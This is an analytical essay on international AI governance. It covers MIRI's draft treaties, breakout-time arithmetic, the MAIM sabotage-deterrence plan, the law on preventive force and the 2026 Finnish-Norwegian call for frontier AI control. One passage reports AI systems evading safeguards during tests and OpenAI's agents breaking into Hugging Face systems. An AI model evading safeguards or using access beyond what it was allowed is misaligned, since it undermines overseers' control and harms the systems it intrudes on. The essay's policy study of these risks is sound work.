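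If one party's satellites detect what looks like an undeclared data centre in another party's territory, the first party notifies the other government, the Director-General and the council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. MIRI adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and thinks even five may be too many.

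If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask for a challenge inspection. Once a majority of the council agrees, the accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The officials could stop someone from driving away with the chips, but not from sending a finished model out over a cable. The agency could inspect each state's territory this way up to 20 times a year, compared with the seven inspections the US wanted in the 1963 test-ban talks.

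A challenge inspection under MIRI's draft needs a majority in favour, whereas one under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead by default. MIRI's version is weaker in this respect because a council member that abstains helps the accused state. The accused state must also approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of acceptable inspectors to prevent last-minute arguments, but a state could still delay inspections by objecting to most of the names.

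If the council then finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring or tighter restrictions, or order the state to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. The agency has no force to seize the hardware, so a state that refused to surrender its chips would keep them until other states acted. MIRI adds that the council could take its recommendations to the General Assembly and the Security Council. No state could veto the council's finding, because the council decides by majority vote, but a permanent member of the Security Council could still veto binding UN sanctions.

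The agency could act faster at declared sites. It could pause a training run it was monitoring if the model showed worrying abilities, and chips would have to stay off whenever inspectors could not verify how they were being used. The draft does not require a council vote for either step. The slower council procedure matters most for hidden sites and for a government that expels the inspectors and continues its AI work.

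### Would the council rule in time?

How long a violator needs is a matter of arithmetic. MIRI rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, which is realistic for a well-run data centre:

time in seconds = FLOP in the training run ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5)

The results below follow from this formula. They are not forecasts by MIRI.

| H100 chips | 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | 10^24 FLOP (training limit) | 10^26 FLOP |
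|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 146 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 56 hours | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 56 hours | 234 days |
| 100,000 | 34 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

Developers can halve these times by training with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training, so their figure for 16 chips and 10^24 FLOP is two years instead of four.

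The September draft sets deadlines for the accused state but none for the council or the inspectors. The next table assumes that each council vote takes a day and that inspectors need two days on site, which would be very quick for an international body.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Days since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | 1.5 |
| Accused state explains | 5 days | 5 |
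| Council votes to inspect | None | 6 |
| Inspectors enter | 24 hours | 7 |
| Inspectors report | None | 9 |
| Council rules on the violation | None | 10 |

Ten days is fast compared with the 15 months between the IAEA Board's finding against Iran in 2005 and the first UN sanctions. If the violator had 1,000 chips and started its run on the day of the complaint, the council would rule 13 days before the run ended. With 10,000 chips, the run would end on the third day, before the state had to explain itself. The draft lets the accuser save time by asking for an inspection immediately. Inspectors might then arrive after two days, when the run would be 86% complete, or already finished if the developers had used 8-bit numbers. In practice, the accuser would also lose the time it took to spot the site by satellite.

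A deadline for the council would help, since a majority that wanted to protect an ally could otherwise delay the vote. Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention more closely, by letting inspections go ahead by default, would also help. But no voting rule can make a council act within the 56 hours that a data centre needs.

However, a model can exceed the limit without being a superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the proposed limit, and nobody lost control of it. If a dangerous model needed 10^26 FLOP, a site with 10,000 chips would take almost eight months to train it, which would give the council plenty of time. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need, so it is unclear whether ten days is fast enough.

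Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips in place shortens the breakout time. If states dismantled both the chips and the chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The drafts let states keep the chips because people benefit from existing AI services, and Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would stop a violator. The drafts require states to gather chips in known places, partly because this makes it easier for other states to disable them.

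### How better methods shorten the time

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP using one twenty-seventh of the computing. Sixteen H100s would then need about 54 days instead of four years. To bring the training time back to four years, the agency would have to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 0.6 of an H100, which would include some home computers.

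Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, according to the same estimate. Another jump that large would leave the agency little time to adjust its limits.

This is the main reason both drafts restrict research. Suppose the ban slowed progress so that a threefold saving took ten years instead of one. After three years, 16 chips would still need almost three years to train a model that matches today's 10^24 FLOP model. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore depends heavily on the research ban. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, called verification of that ban one of the plan's weak points.

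The lower limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, has a gap even without any progress. Sixteen chips can legally stay outside the declared sites, where the agency doesn't monitor them, and they could reach that limit in 146 days, or 73 with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues say the limit on unmonitored clusters may have to fall, perhaps to eight chips, but that would only double the time.

### Protective Actions

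Scher and colleagues hope that quick rulings will persuade governments to wait for the council before they use force. But both drafts let a government take Protective Actions without waiting if it has "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build a superintelligence, or is about to. It could hack into the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The drafts call this self-defence under the UN Charter, which many lawyers would dispute.

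The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Outside emergencies, the government should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the threat as an excuse to overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

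These conditions are looser than they appear. Both drafts presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Yet renting enough computing for 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.1 million at $2 an hour for each H100, which some start-ups could afford. Nobody could reasonably call an air strike a proportionate response to a start-up's illegal training run, but the attacking government would be the first to judge. Any run that takes 56 hours is also "time-sensitive", so the emergency exception could easily become the norm.

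Scher and colleagues reply that states would act against such a threat regardless of a treaty's terms. They argue that stating this openly makes the deterrent clearer and allows the agreement to attach conditions. The argument is reasonable, but the precedents they cite, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, are discouraging because inspectors afterwards lost track of Iran's uranium.

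### Why the US and China took over the council

The version of the plan that Scher presented in August 2025 still relied on an international agency, though he noted that the US-Soviet nuclear treaties had worked without one. The November agreement is much closer to those treaties. Its technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, keeps most of the agency's duties but answers to a council that at first includes only the US and China.

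| | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The US and China, which may add others |
| Voting | Usually a majority, with no veto | Consensus, and each member can veto the technical staff's decisions |
| Challenge inspections | Majority of the council | Both the US and China must agree |
| Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
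| Amendments | Any party can block one | The US and China decide |

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for the new structure, which may explain why the design changed. They argue that no agreement can work unless both countries join, so the voting rules should reflect that. They also argue that a small council can revise the limits quickly as AI changes. Finally, they expect that neither government would rely on an international agency's findings about its rival. Each would run its own verification, and the technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both governments.

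These are good reasons to expect the US and China to prefer the second draft. But the council can act quickly only when its two members agree, and they are least likely to agree when one accuses the other. In those disputes, the council would be as unable to act as the Security Council. If American satellites found a suspicious building in China, China could refuse the inspection, and it could block a finding against it even if the evidence was overwhelming. The US would have the same protection, including against a finding that it had misused Protective Actions.

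The treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents had the same weakness. When the US concluded that Russia was violating the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, it had no court or council to appeal to, and it left the treaty in 2019. Still, the treaty had eliminated a class of missiles by 1991. Two rivals can keep an agreement for years without a body to rule on violations if each can see what the other is doing and both prefer the limits to an arms race.

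The veto over training runs has the opposite effect from the veto over inspections. Under the November draft, a run above 10^22 FLOP can start only if an American and a Chinese inspector are both at the site and approve it. Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed digital keys for the same purpose. Requiring both approvals is safer than the September rule, under which an overworked agency could approve a run by failing to reply. However, each country could also veto a decision by the technical staff to switch off that country's chips. A better design would require both countries to agree before a risky run starts, but let either one demand an inspection.

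The new council might have more power over third countries than the old one. If the US and China wanted an inspection, they could order it in a day without persuading six other governments. Together they also have enough economic and military power to make most countries comply.

### Leaving the agreement, or never joining

A party leaving either MIRI draft agreement must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT and six under Miotti's treaty. During that year, it must hand over or disable its covered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states may still take Protective Actions against it after it has left. A state would therefore gain little by leaving unless it meant to break the rules.

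A government determined to build a superintelligence would ignore the notice period and the training limits, expel the inspectors, and use the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger barriers that the parties could add, such as switches that let the US and China permanently disable each other's chips, or placing data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the hardware. The switches would work faster than any council, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use them in an unrelated dispute.

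States that never join would have no vote and very limited access to hardware. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Even sales of ordinary processors would need the agency's authorisation if the processors were made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, as those in phones and laptops are. Companies in non-member states could still rent AI chips inside member states, where inspectors would watch what they did. As under the Montreal Protocol, the disadvantages of staying out would grow as more countries joined.

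The rule would create an immediate problem with Taiwan, the main producer of AI chips, because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the Agency and the US. This has worked for decades, though Taiwan has obligations but no vote.

### Limits below the level of existing models

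By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, about 30 of them with more than 10^25. Critics can fairly ask why states should ban training runs that have done no obvious harm. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set a low limit on training compute because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute, and because a limit that turned out to be too high might be impossible to correct.

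Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the main naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The precedent is useful but mixed, since Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. AI companies would lose less than the navies did in one way, because they could keep running their existing models. But their investors are paying for the next models, which would be illegal.

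Both drafts allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The September draft required two thirds of the council to approve them, while the November draft let the technical staff grant them unless the US or China objected. Exceptions would make the limit easier to accept, but each would give a cheating laboratory another innocent explanation for a large training run.

### Great powers and authoritarian governments

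Other countries have good reason to distrust a council of only the US and China. The two could raise the limits for everyone whenever it suited them both. Chip suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to give up some customers and admit inspectors to their factories without having a vote. If they left the agreement, they would have to give up their advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues reply that the council can add states with enough power or leverage, and that governments should negotiate its membership themselves. Supplier countries would be wise to insist on seats before signing, because afterwards they could only make recommendations.

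The September council is fairer to these countries, but any eight members could loosen the training limits as well as tighten them. The US and China would also have to accept that states with no advanced AI of their own could outvote them, and neither has shown any sign of accepting that.

Governments could also use the system against their own people, since monitoring scientists and concentrating computing power in a few places would suit an authoritarian state well. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse. Without an agreement, they argue, a private company would probably build the first superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. That comparison assumes the builders could control it, which Scher and colleagues doubt. If the real danger is extinction, heavy monitoring may still be justified, but it remains a serious drawback.

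The November draft reduces that burden slightly. The September treaty let inspectors track the employment and "whereabouts" of AI researchers, but the later text mentions only their employment. It also restricts a narrower range of research and expressly permits work on applications such as drug discovery. However, it lets a researcher's own government supervise interviews by foreign inspectors, which may do more harm than good. Supervision could protect the researcher from pressure by the inspectors, but few people would report a secret government project with an official from that government in the room.

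### Political will

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to stop developing AI, and that their agreement would give up the American lead. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders to act once they understand the risk. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, adds that support for a policy can appear suddenly, for example after a near-disaster or a change in public opinion.

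In the meantime, Scher and colleagues propose smaller steps. The US and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical services. They would set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs. Next they would negotiate binding limits while testing verification methods together. These early steps would be worthwhile even without a final agreement, because each government would know more about what the other was building.

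A gradual approach takes time, but both drafts work best if states adopt them early. The drafts control training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. That may not remain true for long. Once models can do such research, inspectors will also have to check what people use them for, which is much harder and more intrusive than checking how developers train them. A crisis serious enough to persuade the United States and China might come only after that point, and neither draft would then be strict enough.

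## Enforcement by states acting alone

MIRI's draft agreements let a government take Protective Actions before any council has ruled. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a better-known plan that has no council. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that the US and China can keep each other from building a superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's attempt, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each government would gather the evidence, judge it and carry out the response itself, so there would be no council vote to veto.

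### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control might dominate even nuclear-armed states, while a loss of control would endanger everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war becomes more likely when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

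The largest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and rivals could interfere with the construction. A government has less reason to start a project if it expects rivals to stop it before it is finished. The researchers think this deterrence already exists between the AI powers and needs no treaty as long as both sides understand it.

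The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would strike first to stop an AI project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

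The response would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Hendrycks and colleagues also set conditions for keeping the standoff stable. Governments would tell one another what might provoke each step. They would build large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. Inspectors would help distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that serve customers. A stable MAIM would therefore need much of the same verification as a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues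 expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspectors, and they think states would break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

### Could a rival see the red line?

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis objects that rivals could not tell when a state had crossed the red line. Companies hand research over to AI gradually, so no single step clearly counts as a recursion. By the time one is under way, it may also be too late to respond. Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because a state would need inspections to see whether a rival had crossed the red line but would have to threaten an attack to get them. He would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. A treaty that brought in inspectors by agreement would avoid this circularity.

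Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce a superintelligence, and that vague threats can still deter. For example, the US has suggested that it might answer a severe cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly what would provoke that response. But Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that, under the same policy, China would have to risk nuclear war to sabotage an American AI project. Their reading is more persuasive, because the policy discourages the attacks on which MAIM depends.

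Rivals may also misjudge what they see. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress because better methods can matter as much. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Arnold fears that the US might miss a similar breakthrough, or mistake a national cloud-computing programme for a race to superintelligence.

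How much a mistake matters depends on how strong the evidence must be before a government acts. A government that weighed only its own costs and benefits would attack if:

chance that the project would prove decisive × chance that the attack stops it × harm avoided > cost of the attack and any retaliation

A government might think that domination by its rival would be ten times as bad as the war an attack might start. If it is sure the attack would work, a 10% chance that the rival's project would prove decisive is enough to justify attacking. If the attack has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%. If the chance of success is still even but domination would be a hundred times as bad as the war, the threshold falls to 2%. These numbers are invented, but leaders who think their country's survival is at stake could attack on weak evidence. Inspections could help by showing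 that an honest rival's project was less dangerous than it looked.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay, since developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that he knows of, the US and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both without stopping either. He cautions that the sample is small.

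In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks the threat of attack would encourage a state to hurry, because reaching superintelligence first could allow it to prevent the attack. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

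Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence is useful even if it only slows a rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and if it fortified its data centres while refusing inspections, others would learn something about its intentions. They also argue that the danger of war comes from racing towards superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This second argument is partly right, since governments already spy on one another and prepare cyberattacks. But an announced policy of striking first would give both sides more reason to fear an early attack. A few weeks' delay would be more useful alongside a treaty, because it would give a council time to rule.

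Mazarr proposes that the US and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they protect their own by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough gives one country lasting dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. These measures would reduce the temptation to strike first, but hiding and dispersing data centres would make a treaty far harder to verify. Under MIRI's drafts, states would instead gather their chips in known places, which a state that fears sabotage has good reason to refuse.

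### What the Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, so a government that openly threatened to bomb a rival's data centre might already be breaking the law. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or together with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". States must immediately report any action they take in self-defence to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

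Some lawyers read these words literally. The US and many other states also accept anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an imminent attack. The usual test, that the danger must leave "no choice of means", comes from letters about the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Preventive force, used against a threat that may develop later, has much less support. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), by the lawyer Brian Finucane, argues that even the US government has never adopted the preventive theory. The Bush administration came close in 2002, when it argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to be adapted to weapons of mass destruction.

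Training a powerful AI model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that seeking dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and they expect norms to change as governments recognise the danger. Current law gives this view little support. Finucane notes that even possessing nuclear weapons does not by itself entitle other states to use force. The law of self-defence applies even less well to loss of control, because a government that causes an accident has not attacked anyone.

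| Step in the MAIM ladder | Probable position under international law |
|---|---|
| Spying | No general treaty forbids it, though the target's own laws do |
| Covert sabotage | Usually unlawful interference, and force if the physical damage is serious |
| Open cyberattack | Force if its effects resemble those of a conventional attack |
| Physical attack on a data centre | Force, lawful only in self-defence or with the Council's authority |
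| Wider hostilities | The same test, with proportionality harder to show |

An AI treaty would give states more lawful options short of force. International law lets a state harmed by another's breach respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade commitment. They must be proportionate and not involve force. A formal finding that a state had broken the treaty would make countermeasures against it easier to defend.

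Article 53 requires regional organisations to get the Council's authorisation before they take enforcement action. A worldwide AI body would not be a regional organisation, but its members could not give it a right to use force that they lacked themselves. Regional organisations have sometimes acted first anyway. West African states sent troops into Liberia in 1990 and later into Sierra Leone, and the Council approved afterwards, though a permanent member could have vetoed that approval.

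### Consent in a treaty

A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, so a treaty might let other parties enter a violator's territory and disable its chips. States have given similar advance consent in earlier treaties. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 allows it to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to "take action" to restore the constitutional settlement in Cyprus. Turkey cited this treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there, although other governments disputed that "action" included force.

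Lawyers disagree about whether a state's advance consent to the use of force still holds if its government objects when the troops arrive. Supporters can say that a state is not wronged by something it agreed to. But most lawyers consider the ban on aggression a peremptory rule, which no treaty can override, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties in any case. It would be safer for parties to let inspectors switch off or remove specified chips after a formal finding, without giving anyone general permission to bomb.

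Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted them. If forty states agreed that anyone building a superintelligence had lost the protection of Article 2(4), a forty-first state would still have that protection. The MIRI drafts therefore have to rely on self-defence when they allow force against non-parties. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. The strike shows that a powerful state might use force in this way, but not that it has the legal right to. Only the Security Council can authorise force against a non-party that has not attacked anyone and is not about to.

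### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had found no violation.

Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and called it a serious threat to the IAEA's whole safeguards system. It said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, but it imposed no sanctions. The US voted in favour and, according to Finucane, argued that a state's military capacity, however great, did not by itself justify attacking that state in self-defence.

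The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the strike can argue that a working reactor might have given Saddam Hussein a quicker route to a bomb whenever he chose to take it. But French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching the reactor, whereas inspectors did not discover the secret enrichment programme until after the 1991 war.

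By contrast, Syria is not known to have rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, but it had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later. The Statesman notes that this reactor was also not operating. An AI developer could recover more easily than either country, since it could keep copies of its models and code elsewhere. It would still need chips, and a raid would give it a reason to hide them.

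### The legal dispute over the strikes on Iran

Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 manifest violations of the Charter. A group of UN human rights experts, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, saw "no evidence whatsoever" that Iran intended an imminent nuclear attack. The US told the Council that it was defending Israel, which it considered already at war with Iran. This claim had some basis, because Iran had fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024 and supported armed groups fighting Israel. Finucane points out that both Iranian barrages followed Israeli attacks on Iranian targets or Iran's allies.

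Lawyers were more united against the strikes that began in February 2026. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, told Middle East Eye that they were "clearly illegal". Some who had defended the 2025 strikes changed their position. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), by lawyers who had treated the earlier operation as part of Israel's continuing self-defence, says that this argument had become harder to make because ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting and the 2025 strikes had already set back Iran's nuclear programme.

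In *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the U.S. State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, defended the war with Iran by arguing that the conflict had never ended, so the US did not have to show that a new attack was imminent or reconsider whether force was necessary and proportionate. Finucane replies, more convincingly, that Rubinstein confuses the rules on how to fight a war with those on when a state may start one. The Geneva Conventions can apply after the capture of a single soldier. If that were enough to preserve a right to attack, a minor clash could justify a major war years later. Trump had also declared the 2025 war over, and mediators expected talks with Iran to continue the week after the 2026 attack.

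Another argument in Rubinstein's memorandum fits AI more closely. He says that a state cannot be required to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to stop it may come much earlier. Secret development makes waiting more dangerous. A government could say the same about superintelligence, especially if training took only days. But the argument would equally allow China to bomb an American data centre, and the US is unlikely to accept it as a general rule.

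Governments were much more divided than lawyers. China and Russia condemned the 2026 attack, and Spain and Italy rejected its legality. Canada and Australia supported it, while Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was not the time to lecture allies. The *Crossroads* commentary suggests that some governments saw the attack as illegal but legitimate, as many saw NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999. It also blames the Security Council's failure to deal with Iran. The ban on force may therefore give a weaker, unpopular state little protection. The US and China can rely on their own armed forces, so preventive attack is hardest to use against the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

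### Findings as a restraint or a pretext

Favourable or inconclusive inspection reports have not reliably stopped governments from attacking. Israel bombed Osirak although the IAEA had reported no violation, and the US and the UK invaded Iraq in 2003 although inspectors had found no banned stockpiles. But nobody bombed Iran's nuclear sites between 2015 and 2018, when the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal. The reports may have helped prevent an attack, but the limits in the deal also made one less urgent.

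A finding that a state has broken a treaty gives other states no legal right to attack it, because breaking a treaty is not an armed attack. They may still use the finding to argue for an attack. Rubinstein lists "defiance of international safeguards" among the factors policymakers may weigh when judging whether a nuclear attack is imminent. States could likewise cite an AI council's ruling as evidence for a military response the council never recommended. Some council members might then vote against a well-founded finding because they feared a war.

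Inspections are more likely to prevent a mistaken attack than to cause one, if states trust them enough to let inspectors in. Inspectors can show a nervous government that a suspicious data centre is harmless, when it would otherwise have to rely on its own intelligence. Even if the government ignores their report, its allies and legislature can use it to oppose an attack.

The treaty could state that a finding does not authorise force, and could attach fixed, non-military penalties to it. It could also forbid attacks on declared sites while inspectors have full access to them. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 1988, promising not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, and neither is known to have attacked a listed site, although they fought in 1999 and 2025. A comparable promise for data centres would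 give governments a reason to declare them, because hidden sites would not be protected.

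## The 2026 proposal for an international AI institution

The AI councils described so far exist only in researchers' drafts. In September 2026 a group of governments proposed a much weaker international AI institution. They did not propose to limit AI development, and they left open who would rule on a violation or respond to one.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

By the middle of that month, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was calling other leaders about warnings from people inside AI companies. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes to help, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek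 summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on Stubb's official presidential website. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. The signatories want companies to test these models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing international mechanisms and to "explore" creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

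The call includes no pause, cap on training runs, sanctions or power to compel a state or a company. It also does not create an agency or define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The institution might therefore do little beyond helping with detection. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, or only agreeing on tests for national regulators to use. Nobody would be responsible for determining non-compliance. The power to convene states adds little, because UN members can already ask for a meeting of the General Assembly or the Security Council.

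The trigger would also come late, because developers mostly learn what a model can do by testing it after training. States could meet sooner if developers had to report large training runs in advance and the institution convened states whenever a planned run seemed likely to cross a threshold.

The vague wording made the call easier to sign. At its launch it had 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two signatories were from Finland, and another was the president of the European Commission. Some press reports misreported this as 22 countries. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By 30 October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call. None of the first signatories represented a permanent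 member of the Security Council.

### Where the institution would belong

The comparison with the IAEA predates the 2026 proposal. In May 2023, OpenAI head Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, able to inspect AI systems and require audits. That summer, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea.

The UN's own advisers were less keen. Burleigh (2024), in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency for AI*, reported that Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the UN's AI advisory body, opposed such an agency. The advisers' final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue instead. But it added that a stronger institution, with powers of verification and enforcement, might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. The signatories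 of the 2026 proposal believe the risks have since grown more serious. They point to AI systems that had evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Stubb told Politico that he and Støre would personally prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN framework, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But he wanted to leave open whether it would be part of the UN, so that nobody would reject it for that reason alone. He had reason to worry about the US, which had announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. However, the US stayed in the IAEA and used it that September to press the case against Iran. The US might therefore support international inspectors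 despite its objections to the UN, at least when they inspect other countries.

Støre told Politico he would be encouraged if the G7 and the G20 took up the proposal, because both are more focused than the UN. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, so it excludes China, and the US is due to chair it in 2027. The G20, a group of large economies, includes the US, China and Russia, and Britain chairs it in 2027. Both groups could negotiate a design for the institution, but they decide by consensus and have no inspectors.

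Carney has suggested a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate banking rules. It has no founding treaty and cannot force countries to follow its standards, but governments that want foreign investors' trust often follow them. A similar AI board could start quickly, but it would have little influence over a government that did not care about that trust.

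An agency modelled on the IAEA would be a separate body even if it belonged to the UN system. The IAEA has its own treaty, and a 1957 agreement links it to the UN. The founders of an AI agency could arrange a similar agreement and still write fixed penalties into the agency's treaty.

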